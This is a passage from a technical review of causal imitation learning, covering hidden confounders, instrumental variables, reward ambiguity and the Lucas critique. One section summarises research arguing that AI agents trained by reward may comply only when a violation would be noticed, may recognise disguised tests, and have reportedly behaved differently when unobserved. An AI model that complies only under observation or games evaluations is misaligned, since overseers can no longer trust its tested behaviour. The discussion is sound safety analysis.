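Recording either the monitoring or the people would close the path. With either input, the clone takes the shortcut at 5% of steps when people are there and 90% when they are not, which brings near misses back to 4%. The imitator needs the input at deployment as well as in the training data. The two repairs differ if the operator later stops monitoring a yard that people still use. A clone that relies on the monitoring would then take the shortcut at 90% of steps, while one with a people detector would stay at 5%. The banner about camera logs is only an effect of the monitoring, so using it as an input narrows the gap but does not close the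 path. A clone that uses it causes near misses at 8.4% of steps.

The imitator does not always need to observe the variable that the demonstrator used. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns and an imitator without a microphone. The cars in front, behind and to the side determine when a horn sounds, so an imitator with cameras on all of them can work out what the driver heard and match the driver's perfect score. Without the side camera, it scores 0.5 under any policy.

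Which case applies also depends on the outcome the engineer chooses. If monitoring is random but she wants to reproduce the fines, monitoring affects the outcome directly, and the clone incurs fines at 17.6% of steps, compared with 4% for the demonstrators. The same log can therefore be good enough to reproduce near misses but not fines.

The second case has another remedy if the engineer knows how often each route causes near misses when a robot is told to take it. Here the shortcut causes them at 80% of steps and the detour never does, so a robot that took the shortcut at a random 5% of steps would cause near misses at 5% × 80% = 4% of steps, as the demonstrators did. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which the engineer can calculate these rates from the log alone, for example when the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step. In their test, which used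 images of handwritten digits as the intermediate step, the imitator's outcome probabilities differed from the demonstrator's by a total of 0.063, compared with 0.190 for ordinary cloning. The method matches only the outcome it targets, so deliveries in the yard would slow down because the robots would take the shortcut at 5% of steps instead of 22%.

### Inputs that make the clone worse

The criterion can also require withholding an input from the imitator. Zhang and colleagues adapted real motorway recordings to include the braking of a car in the left lane. This braking was a collider because the unseen tail light and unrecorded weather both influenced it. The tail light also influenced the driver, and the weather also influenced the outcome. An imitator that ignored the left-hand car reproduced the outcome probabilities to within 0.002, while a clone that used everything in the recordings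 was off by 0.294.

Tagor and colleagues work out a small example exactly. A robot at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. During the demonstrations, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the two routes succeed equally often. The demonstrator can't sense the wind and takes the route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The imitator can't sense which way it is facing, but it has a compass that the wind reverses.

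| Policy | Success with wind 25% of the time | Success with wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone without compass, sampling its actions | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone without compass, most likely action | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Clone with compass, sampling its actions | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Clone with compass, most likely action | 68.8% | 39.6% |

The compass helps to predict the demonstrator's choices, which did not depend on the wind. But a clone that follows the compass takes the exposed route more often when the wind is blowing. In the original weather, the loss is small enough to be mistaken for noise in an evaluation. Tagor and colleagues also prove that reweighting the recorded situations can't remove the error, because the policy that follows the compass best predicts the demonstrator in every one of them.

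### Several actions in a row

Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to sequences by working backwards. The engineer finds an admissible set for the last action, redraws the diagram with the imitator's policy in place of the demonstrator's, and moves on to the action before it. Each action must either have an admissible set in the redrawn diagram or no longer affect the outcome once the imitator controls the later actions. They prove that this sequential π-backdoor criterion is again necessary and sufficient, and they give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs in polynomial time if any exist.

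As an example of the first test, suppose that monitoring is again random and that the gravel in the yard needs repair whenever a robot takes the shortcut on both steps of a two-step episode. The demonstrators do this in 16.4% of episodes. The criterion allows the clone no inputs on the first step and only its first route as input on the second. The resulting clone takes the shortcut on the first step with probability 22%, then repeats it with probability 74.5%, so it also damages the gravel in 16.4% of episodes. A clone that ignored its own history would do so in only 4.8%. Self-delusion, the clone's use of its own past actions as evidence, lets it match the demonstrators' rate of damage here because the outcome depends only on the sequence of routes.

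Giving the second step another clue would break the match. If that clue is the lamp that is lit slightly more often under monitoring, the rate falls to 16.1%, because the lamp depends on the actual monitoring and the clone's first step does not.

The second test covers mistakes that a later action can make up for. Suppose the demonstrator chooses its lane out of the depot based on a notice about visitors, then continues in the direction of that lane at the yard gate. The imitator never receives the notice, so it will often choose the wrong lane, but at the gate it can see whether people are in the yard. If its choice there depends on the people and not on its lane, the earlier mistake has no effect on near misses. This works only if the people are visible before the imitator has to choose at the gate.

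Kumor and colleagues tested how much the choice of inputs matters in less contrived settings by drawing 10,000 random worlds for each of four small diagrams. In the diagram where a later action had to make up for an earlier one, cloning missed the demonstrator's average outcome by 0.04% with the criterion's inputs and by 0.26% with all available inputs. The average error was still only 0.19% in a diagram that was not imitable at all, so we can infer little about the size of the loss from a failure to meet the criterion.

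### Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn

In July 2026, Tagor and colleagues tested the sequential criterion on much longer tasks, in which a simulated ant or humanoid robot finds its way through a maze in up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The ant has the compass that responds to wind. The humanoid has a vibration sensor that stands in for its hidden velocity and responds to earth tremors. Computing the right inputs for every step would be impractical, so they assumed that hidden influences reach back only a few steps and that the diagram repeats over time. They could then solve a short window once and reuse the answer.

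They combine this with two existing methods. SQIL gives a reward of 1 to every recorded step of the demonstrator and 0 to every step of the imitator, then applies reinforcement learning, which teaches the imitator to return to situations like the demonstrator's. IQ-Learn estimates the value of each action, and these estimates imply a reward consistent with the demonstrations. The causal version of each method uses the same settings as the ordinary one but leaves out the misleading sensor. The table shows how often each version reached the goal after the wind or tremors had changed.

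| Maze | Demonstrator | Causal SQIL | SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 19.1% | 2.4% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

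A fourth method pits the imitator against a network trained to distinguish it from the demonstrator. With the right inputs, it reached 74.1% and 7.3% in the ant mazes, compared with 0% without them. It failed in both humanoid mazes either way.

The differences in the ant mazes are far too large to be chance, even with only three training runs per method. In the large humanoid maze, the demonstrator itself rarely succeeds and the test had only 100 episodes, so that row is not enough to rank the methods. Under the original wind, the ordinary versions did about as well as the causal ones and sometimes better, so a test under the demonstration conditions would not have revealed the problem. The researchers designed the sensors to mislead, so the results show the value of knowing which input to drop, but not how often real data contain such an input. Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn also need up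 to two million steps of practice in the environment. Only causal cloning learns from the log alone, and it falls behind as the mazes get longer.

### Hidden causes the demonstrator sees and hidden causes it does not

The yard's penalty is privileged information because the demonstrator knows about it and reacts to it. Other hidden causes affect the recorded action without the demonstrator's knowledge. For example, a crosswind might push robots to the left for several steps at a time, while the log records their actual movements. The wind tends to still be pushing the robots that are already too far left, so the log may show them moving further left even if each was steering right to correct, and a clone would learn to drift towards the fence.

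Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put both kinds into one equation:

recorded action = π_E(state, privileged information) + noise

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Consider an airline whose staff set prices with seasonal events in mind, while fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the staff at the time, also move the final price. The dataset contains neither the events nor the costs. An imitator should try to infer the events from the price history, because the staff had reasons to respond to them, but it should not learn the cost fluctuations, which were never part of anyone's policy. A clone trained on the history can't tell the two apart, so it learns both.

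Privileged information and noise therefore need opposite corrections. For privileged information, the imitator needs more history or better sensors to infer what the demonstrator knew. For noise, the engineer has to remove a correlation that the history contains. Treating a hidden fine as noise gives her, at best, a policy averaged over the fine, while treating the crosswind as privileged information makes the imitator look for reasons behind the effects of the wind.

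### Random audits as an instrument

Economists remove such correlations with an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the supposed cause but is unrelated to the confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of fuel prices, which change airline ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly. An analyst can use fuel prices to separate the effect of ticket prices on sales from the effect of the holiday season on both.

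For a penalty, an audit lottery can play this role. In a hypothetical yard, the robots react to both the crowd and the fine, but the log includes the fine and not the crowd. Half of all shifts are busy. In quiet shifts the robots cross on 90% of trips without a fine and 40% with one, and in busy shifts on 60% and 10%, so the fine lowers the crossing rate by 50 percentage points in both. The operator imposes the fine in 20% of quiet shifts and 60% of busy ones. Head office picks half of the shifts at random for an audit, and an audit raises both of these percentages by 30 points.

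The robots crossed on 20% of trips in shifts with the fine and 82% in shifts without it. This 62-point difference overstates the fine's effect, because the fined shifts were also busier. Comparing audited with unaudited shifts avoids the problem, because a lottery assigns audits regardless of crowding. Audits raise the share of fined shifts from 40% to 70% and lower the crossing rate from 55% to 40%. Dividing the 15-point fall by the 30-point rise gives the correct effect of 50 points. With the overall averages, the engineer can then calculate that the robots would cross on average on 75% of trips under the unpenalised policy and 25% under the always-penalised policy.

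Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, list the three conditions that an instrument has to meet:

- It must be associated with the supposed cause. Here, audits must change how often the fine applies.
- It must be independent of the confounder, which the lottery ensures.
- It must have no direct path to the result. Auditors who stood in the yard and made robots steer around them would break this condition.

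The calculation also assumes that the fine has the same effect in every shift. If the effect varied, the result would be an average over the shifts in which the audit determined whether the fine applied. If nobody had recorded the fine, we could still learn from the audits that enforcement reduces crossings by 15 points, but not what effect a guaranteed fine would have.

### Past states as instruments

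Few logs contain a lottery, so the imitation methods use past events as instruments. If gusts never last longer than *k* steps, whatever happened more than *k* steps ago is unrelated to the current gust but still helps predict the robot's current position. Shao and colleagues look for a policy whose errors average zero given any such older history. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to predict the last *k* steps from the older history, then trains the policy on these predicted steps, which are unrelated to the current gust.

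The experiments tested DML-IL on a simulated version of the ticket example and on three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed, which the demonstrator knew but the log omitted. Each imitator learned from 40 runs of 500 steps. Behavioural cloning did little better than random actions in the ticket task, and giving it the history didn't help. ResiduIL, an earlier method that removes noise but ignores privileged information, did better, and DML-IL did best in all four tasks. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and in the ticket task it had nearly disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because history that old is of little use for predicting the present. The bound on DML-IL's shortfall grows with the square of the number of steps, so it doesn't rule out self-delusion.

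DML-IL needs *k* or an upper limit on it. Zeng and colleagues try to find the instrument from the data. Their method, C2L, takes a past state as a candidate, estimates a policy with it, and checks whether the remaining errors are independent of that state. In three simulated control tasks, with up to 50 demonstrations and noise lasting three to seven steps, it eventually picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time, and about 90% in the two robot tasks. On average over five runs, the resulting policies beat cloning, ResiduIL and a related method. They also did better with the confounding removed, so at least part of the advantage must come from something else. In a linear system with normally distributed noise, every candidate passes the check, including the invalid ones.

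### What the engineer has to know beforehand

A log of routes looks the same whether the operator monitors at random or only when people are in the yard, but the clone has near misses as often as the demonstrators in the first case and more than four times as often in the second. Kumor and colleagues list the need to supply the causal diagram as a main limitation of their method, and Tagor and colleagues depend on it too. Sometimes a little extra data can test the crucial arrow in the diagram. Here, counting people in the yard for a few weeks would show whether their presence is correlated with monitoring.

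The instrumental methods replace the full diagram with other assumptions. DML-IL requires noise that adds to the action and fades within a known time. Shao and colleagues say that the data generally can't confirm this time limit, and that the method doesn't suit healthcare, where confounding is typically more complex. A fine that lasts for a whole shift would break the time limit if the engineer mistook it for noise, because it affects every step of the shift.

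The imitability results also require people to agree on which outcome to reproduce. A clone that matches the demonstrators' near misses also reproduces those they caused by breaking the rule when nobody was monitoring, and it may do worse than they did on fines or delivery times. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an extension that can improve on the demonstrator, but it needs some knowledge of the reward's form, and inferring a reward from behaviour is a separate problem.

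## Inferring the hidden incentive from behaviour: limits in theory and tests in economics

An engineer who knew the fine and how much the demonstrators valued the shortcut could calculate how they would act with the fine, without it, or under a fine that nobody has tried. She could then train the imitator on whichever of these policies she wanted, instead of relying on the average that behavioural cloning produces. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to estimate both the fine and the value of the shortcut from behaviour. Its main difficulty is that behaviour under one set of incentives usually fits many combinations of preferences and penalties.

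### Many rewards fit the same record

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for every action explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Researchers usually exclude such answers by assuming a formula that links rewards to choices. For a single step in the yard, a common choice is

log(P(shortcut) / P(detour)) = v − f

where *v* is what the shortcut is worth to the demonstrators and *f* is what the fine costs them. If they take the shortcut at 5% of monitored steps, v − f is −2.9. The log doesn't determine how that figure divides between the two terms, and at least three kinds of demonstrator would produce it.

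| Demonstrator | v | f | Shortcut rate with the fine | Shortcut rate if the operator lifts the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterred: wants the shortcut but fears the fine | 2.2 | 5.1 | 5% | 90% |
| Indifferent to the shortcut, fears the fine | 0 | 2.9 | 5% | 50% |
| Unwilling: dislikes the shortcut, ignores the fine | −2.9 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

If the demonstrators never take the shortcut, the log is even less informative, because an agent fully deterred by the fine and an agent with no wish to break the rule leave the same list of detours.

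More records of the same kind would not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data. They also examine whether the ambiguity left by each kind of data matters for what an engineer wants to do with the reward. In the yard, it does no harm if she only wants to predict behaviour under the existing fine, since all three rows give 5%. It does matter if she wants to predict behaviour without the fine.

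Variation in the fine removes the ambiguity if someone recorded it. If the log marks the unmonitored episodes and the demonstrators took the shortcut at 90% of steps in them, *v* must be 2.2 and *f* 5.1. The engineer can then predict the effect of halving the fine. The difference becomes 2.2 − 2.6 = −0.4, which means a shortcut rate of 41%. Only the inferred incentives can provide this prediction, because a clone with the fine as an input has no examples of a half-sized fine. The prediction's accuracy depends on the assumed formula.

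Tasks with several steps add another ambiguity, known as potential shaping. Suppose we pay the robot 5 points for every step that starts in a certain corridor and charge it 5 points for every step that ends there. Over a whole route the payments cancel, so the robot has no reason to change its behaviour. In general, we can pick any number η(s) for each situation *s* and change the reward by

η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

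where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount on future rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relates this to safety limits. For an unconstrained agent that follows a choice formula like the one above, earlier work had shown that potential shaping is the only ambiguity left. A limit that actually restrains the agent adds a second one. If the operator allowed shortcuts at no more than 5% of steps and the demonstrators used their whole allowance, the log would show that *v* is at least −2.9 and would set no upper bound on it. Demonstrators with a mild preference for the shortcut and demonstrators desperate to take it would both stop at 5%.

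### Learning the rule instead of the reward

Some researchers take the reward as known and try to infer the constraints. If a robot is rewarded for speed but still takes the longer way round a yard, some constraint must be keeping it out. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm trains a policy to maximise the known reward under the current estimate of the constraints, compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the constraints, and repeats until the two match. Because many pairs of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour, these methods generally fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations.

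The result can be useful to an engineer who wants the always-penalised policy. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) learned constraints from rule-abiding simulated agents and transferred them to agents with different bodies or different rewards. A constraint such as "stay out of the yard" applies to a robot with wheels or legs, whereas a clone of the wheeled robot would be of little use to the legged one.

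When the data fit more than one explanation, the assumed reward determines which one the algorithm infers. If the robots avoid the yard because the ground is muddy, but the engineer's reward omits mud, the algorithm will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which learns limits on a running total rather than outright bans, describes a similar problem. If the demonstrators are imperfect, its method would probably find constraints under which their mistakes look optimal. The method also takes the reward as given and learns only one constraint, for the reason Ng and Russell identified.

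Because the algorithm prefers the smallest set of constraints, it also can't infer a rule that no demonstrator had a reason to break. If the site also closes a loading ramp that the parcel robots never need to use, the algorithm has no grounds for inferring the ban, and a new robot that needs to reach the top of the ramp would drive up it. An engineer also can't tell from the inferred constraint why the demonstrators obeyed. This doesn't matter for the always-penalised policy, but an engineer who wants the responsive policy has to know whether they were reacting to the fine.

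### Punishments that nobody triggers

Sometimes the missing incentive is another agent's reaction. For example, two robots might share a narrow gate and take turns, each earning 2 points per round. A robot that jumps the queue earns 3 points in that round, but the other robot then blocks it from earning anything for ten rounds. Jumping gains 1 point and loses 20, so neither robot does it. The log contains thousands of rounds of turn-taking and no blocking.

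An imitator trained on this log can match the robots perfectly while everyone takes turns. The data don't determine what the imitator does after someone jumps the queue, and it may keep yielding. A newcomer could then jump the queue in every round and gain 100 points over 100 rounds. The threat of blocking kept the original robots cooperative, but the imitator never learned to carry it out.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove that this problem is general. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends actions to several agents, and a learner that imitates it. The value gap is the most that any agent would lose if everyone followed the learner's recommendations instead of the original mediator's. A mediator's regret is the most that any agent could gain by ignoring its recommendations, and the regret gap is the learner's regret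 minus the original mediator's. They construct a game in which the learner reproduces every situation and action exactly as often as the original mediator, so the value gap is zero under any reward, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game. In this game, one agent's disobedience leads to a situation that is absent from the demonstrations. The original mediator would have made the disobedience unprofitable there, but the learner cannot infer how from the demonstrations.

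Unlimited demonstrations wouldn't close this gap. Neither would letting the learner practise in the environment, because it still wouldn't learn what the mediator would have recommended. Tang and colleagues give two conditions under which the gap can shrink.

If the demonstrations reach every possible situation, perhaps through occasional accidents, the log contains some of the missing reactions, but ordinary cloning may still learn them badly. If rounds after a queue-jump make up 0.1% of the log, an imitator could get every one of them wrong and have an average error of only 0.1%. The bound for cloning therefore divides the error by β, the rarest situation's share of the demonstrations. The MALICE method removes this factor by weighting each recorded situation according to how often it would occur if some agent disobeyed.

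The other condition is that the mediator remains available for questions. In BLADES, the multi-agent counterpart of DAgger, each agent tries each possible form of disobedience in turn, and the mediator labels the resulting situations with its recommendations. Both guarantees assume that a single act of disobedience can do only limited damage. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work, and trying every form of disobedience would be laborious outside small games.

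A governed trace can have the same defect. The better the sanctions work, the fewer violations the trace contains, so the less an imitator can learn from it about how the operator or the other agents would respond to a violation.

### An argument about compliance that nobody checks

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, November 2026) makes a related argument about AI agents trained by rewarding and penalising their behaviour. It claims that training records cannot show whether such an agent complies unconditionally or only where someone would notice a violation.

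1. Training shapes a policy only through the rewards it gives in scored episodes, meaning those whose records feed back into training.
2. A reward can represent a norm only as a price for breaking it. An agent that weighs gains against costs will therefore break the norm whenever the gain is large enough.
3. Training charges this price only for violations that it registers. An agent that always complies and an agent that complies only where someone would notice both pay nothing.
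4. Training also rewards finishing the task, and sometimes only an unnoticed violation will finish it. Baum and colleagues call the strength of this reward "goal pressure". It makes the conditional policy more likely than the unconditional one.
5. Deployed agents act mostly in unscored episodes. They can often tell whether a violation would be noticed, they can sometimes influence this, and they may face larger gains than any in training.

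Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal and must not forward private messages. The table lists their three kinds of episode and adds the effect of each on cloning.

| Episode | Agent that always complies | Agent that complies only if noticed | Effect of reward-based training | Effect of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed: training would register a violation | Forwards nothing | Forwards nothing | None | Copies the compliance |
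| Missed: training scores the episode but would overlook the violation | Forwards nothing, and the deal stalls | Forwards a message and closes the deal | Favours the conditional agent | Copies whichever action the record contains |
| Unscored: the episode never reaches training | Forwards nothing | Forwards a message when it pays | None | None |

Baum and colleagues also hold that no benefit to the task should justify violating certain norms, such as keeping confidences or leaving oversight mechanisms alone. Relying on an agent to keep such a norm would require evidence of how it behaves when no one would notice a violation, which they argue nobody can currently supply. They conclude that designers should make these violations impossible where they can, for example by holding every message to an unauthorised recipient until a human approves it. The equivalent in the yard is a locked gate,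 which works whichever policy the robot has learned.

Baum and colleagues compare the missing evidence to data "missing not at random", a statistical term for values whose absence depends on the values themselves, as when people with high incomes decline to answer an income survey. Suppose that the robots in the yard keep a log only in the monitored 80% of episodes, and that they take the shortcut at 5% of logged steps. The overall rate could then be anything from 4%, if they never take it elsewhere, to 24%, if they always do. Logging more monitored episodes would make the 5% more precise without narrowing this range. If the operator instead deleted a random fifth of all logs, and the robots could not tell which, 5% in the remaining logs would be a fair estimate of the overall rate.

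### Which steps apply to cloning

In a footnote, Baum and colleagues say their point about prices does not apply to supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, because it attaches no penalty to violations. They say their point about indistinguishable policies does apply, because demonstrations are "equally silent on unnoticed conduct".

Steps 2 and 4 do need a reward. Behavioural cloning gives no reward for closing a deal, so it has no goal pressure of its own, and a clone doesn't weigh a gain against a fine. It can still copy the choices its demonstrators made by weighing them. If they took the shortcut whenever a parcel was late and the log records lateness, the clone will also take the shortcut for late parcels.

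However, the footnote's claim about the data is too broad. In reward-based training, a violation that the scorer overlooks counts as compliance. A log used for cloning records the action whether or not anyone noticed that it broke a rule. The yard log in the earlier sections includes the unmonitored episodes with all their shortcuts, and the clone learns from them. Unnoticed violations are missing from demonstrations only if recording stops where supervision stops, or if the demonstrators behave well because they know they are being recorded. The second case is probably common, since a visible log is a form of supervision.

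Filtering can bring back a version of step 4 without any reward, because it selects for concealment. Suppose that demonstrators break a rule in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and a reviewer catches and deletes 80 of those episodes. The remaining 920 contain 20 violations, all of a kind she overlooks. A clone trained on them will break the rule less often than the demonstrators did, but its violations will tend to be ones that the same reviewer would miss.

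### Simplicity and disguised tests

When two policies fit the data equally well, the learning algorithm's biases determine which one it learns. A bias towards simplicity could favour always complying, since that policy doesn't require the agent to estimate whether anyone is watching. Baum and colleagues accept this, but reply that pretrained language models can already recognise many tests, so a conditional policy adds little complexity. They add that simplicity only matters when policies fit the data about equally well, and that under goal pressure the unconditional policy fits worse.

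The second reply depends on the task reward, so it does not apply to a clone of demonstrators who complied in every recorded episode. Both policies fit such a log equally well, and simplicity may well favour compliance. A mixed log favours the conditional policy, which fits it better. For instance, the banner about camera logs considerably improved the clone's predictions of the demonstrators.

An engineer could also test the policy in situations that look unobserved, for example by taking down the banner and filming with a hidden camera. Baum and colleagues accept that a violation in such a test reveals a conditional policy. A pass is weaker evidence because the agent may have recognised the test, and they argue that no test can rule this out. They also think training on disguised tests would not solve the problem, because a conditional policy could come to rely on whatever still distinguishes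 the tests from real use.

How strongly a pass counts as evidence against a conditional policy depends on how often a conditional agent would recognise a disguised test. If it recognised half of them, independently each time, and broke the rule whenever it was fooled, it would pass ten tests in a row about once in a thousand attempts. If it recognised 95% of tests, it would pass all ten about 60% of the time. Passing disguised tests can therefore be strong evidence against a conditional policy when someone can put an upper limit on the recognition rate. Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for capable agents, and they expect recognition to improve. They cite a measurement in which the best model, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, identified which was which about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans.

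A simple imitator, such as a robot whose inputs contain no trace of the monitoring, will act the same way whether or not the operator is watching, and the engineer can confirm this by listing the inputs. But the argument is strongest for agents that read varied text, choose their own tools and can work out much about their circumstances. Baum and colleagues point to cases in which such agents behaved differently when they thought nobody was checking, though they note that the pattern varies between models.

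### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when governments used statistical models of past behaviour to compare possible policies. These models had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

where *y* describes the economy, *x* the government's policy, and *e* random shocks. Forecasters estimated θ, a set of fixed numbers, from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they changed *x* and left θ alone. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that θ summarises the decisions people made under the old policy, and that they will decide differently once they understand the new one. He did not dispute that the models forecast well in the short run. His point was that good forecasts under existing policy are no evidence about what would happen under another, and the same is true of a clone's accuracy on held-out records.

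The yard offers a simple case. Suppose that the operator goes on monitoring 80% of episodes but stops telling the robots which ones. A clone that has no information about the monitoring still takes the shortcut at 22% of steps, the average in the old log. Demonstrators who weigh the expected fine would now face 0.8 × 5.1 = 4.1 in every episode, and they would take the shortcut at about 13% of steps. Their wishes, the fine and the amount of monitoring are all the same as before, and only their information has changed. (This matches the 12.8% that reverse KL gave earlier, because both calculations average the log-odds of the two regimes.)

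One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit, which refunds firms part of the cost of new equipment. Firms have more reason to buy now if they expect the credit to end soon than if they expect it to last. Using a 14% cost of capital and 15% yearly depreciation, Lucas calculated that switching on a credit that comes often but never lasts would raise the amount of equipment firms want about seven times as much as introducing a permanent credit. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. To simplify, he assumed that firms could adjust fully within a year, and he expected slower adjustment to reduce the ratio. Even so, an analyst who estimated firms' response to one kind of credit could be badly wrong about their response to another.

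A correlation can also disappear entirely when policy changes. Lucas describes sellers who produce more when the price of their goods rises, because they can't immediately tell a rise in demand for those goods from general inflation. Higher inflation therefore goes with higher output in the statistics. But if the government raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and their output returns to normal.

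The Lucas critique makes the engineer's task harder, because she needs to know what the demonstrators believed about the rule as well as what they wanted. Lucas still thought that economists could make good quantitative predictions about policies that follow a fixed, fairly simple rule known to both the forecaster and the people affected. A fine with a published schedule would meet these conditions, unlike one that depends on a supervisor's mood.

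### A successful forecast: school subsidies in Mexico

PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, let economists test unusually directly whether they could infer incentives from behaviour. From 1998, it paid poor rural families whose children attended at least 85% of school days. Payments, including some other aid, averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of family income. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group.

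In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), Todd and Wolpin tried to predict the subsidy's effect without data on how families behaved while receiving it. (The study appeared in a journal in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.) They fitted their model to data on the control families, and on the other families before the payments began. In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each older child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. They weigh household income against their children's schooling and leisure, and they take the future into account.

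School had no direct price in these data, so Todd and Wolpin could not observe how families responded to different prices. But the wage a child could earn did vary, for example with the distance to the nearest city. A child at school gives up that wage, which makes it a hidden cost of schooling. Todd and Wolpin estimated how families responded to this cost and then treated the subsidy as a reduction in it.

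For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model predicted attendance of 74.9% for girls and 77.1% for boys. The actual rates were 74.4% and 76.3%. Predicting the effect of the subsidy is a harder test, because a model can be nearly right about the level of attendance and still be wrong about the change. For girls, the model predicted an increase of up to 10.1 percentage points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. For boys, it predicted a similar increase, but the measured effect was smaller and mostly not statistically distinguishable from zero. The model also overestimated attendance among children who had finished the sixth grade but were behind in school, by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

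The forecast worked as well as it did because the data recorded variation in a close substitute for the missing incentive. An engineer could try the same with a log from a yard that has never had a fine. If robots take the shortcut at 90% of steps when it saves 4 points and at 50% when it saves nothing, a 4-point fine should reduce the 90% to 50%. This assumes that a point lost to a fine matters as much as a point lost to delay. Todd and Wolpin had to make the same kind of assumption about subsidies and children's earnings. They note that a rival model by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago let the two have different effects, but estimating it required data from families who had received the subsidy.

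Todd and Wolpin used their estimates to simulate untried programmes. They predicted that an unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year would raise schooling by only about a fifth as much as the actual subsidy, at around ten times the cost per family. The experiment did not test these predictions, which depend more heavily on the model than the original forecast did.

### A fine that changed what parents believed

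The assumption that a fine acts like any other cost fails in the best-known study of a small penalty. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. In week 5, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres never had one. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published figures.

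| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after its removal. A model that treated lateness as a convenience with a price would have predicted that lateness would fall under the fine and then return to its old level. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, this time with data on individual families. Lateness again rose with the fine and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before.

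Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, which correspond to the deterred and the unwilling demonstrator. In the first, parents limited their lateness because they feared an unspecified sanction. The contract didn't cover lateness, so for all parents knew, an owner might expel a child. The researchers model this as a game with two equally likely types of owner, a severe one who can expel children and a mild one who can only impose a fine smaller than the value of being late. Parents can't tell the types apart, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither type reacts. No sanction ever occurs, so the record contains no sign of the threat that restrains them. When an owner announces a small fine, she reveals that she is mild. Parents then come as late as they like, and cancelling the fine does not restore their uncertainty.

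In the second explanation, parents held back because they felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness. The fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy, and they still saw it that way after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't decide between the two explanations from their data. The four weeks of records from before the fine could not have settled it either, and an analyst who misread the parents' reasons would have misjudged even the direction of the fine's effect. The researchers do not claim that fines always backfire, and they expect that a large enough one would have reduced lateness.

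The contrast with Mexico suggests that an engineer can rely on inferred incentives when a policy changes a cost people already face. Todd and Wolpin could treat the new payment as such a change, while the day-care fine changed what parents believed about the owner or their own obligations. A formula for weighing costs would have missed that effect unless it included those beliefs.

The day-care results also complicate the choice of a target. An unpenalised policy could mean the behaviour of parents who had never faced a fine (about 8 late arrivals a week) or of parents whose fine had been lifted (about 19). Neither group faced a fine at the time, so a log of current fines would show zero for both. An engineer would also need a record of past fines to tell them apart.

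## Experiments in simulated control and driving: false cues and repeated actions

A simulator lets researchers add or remove a single input while keeping the demonstrations the same, which isn't possible with families in Mexico or Haifa. Several groups have done this with games, walking robots and cars. They often found that an imitator with an extra input predicted the demonstrator better but performed worse once it took control.

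### Planting the previous action

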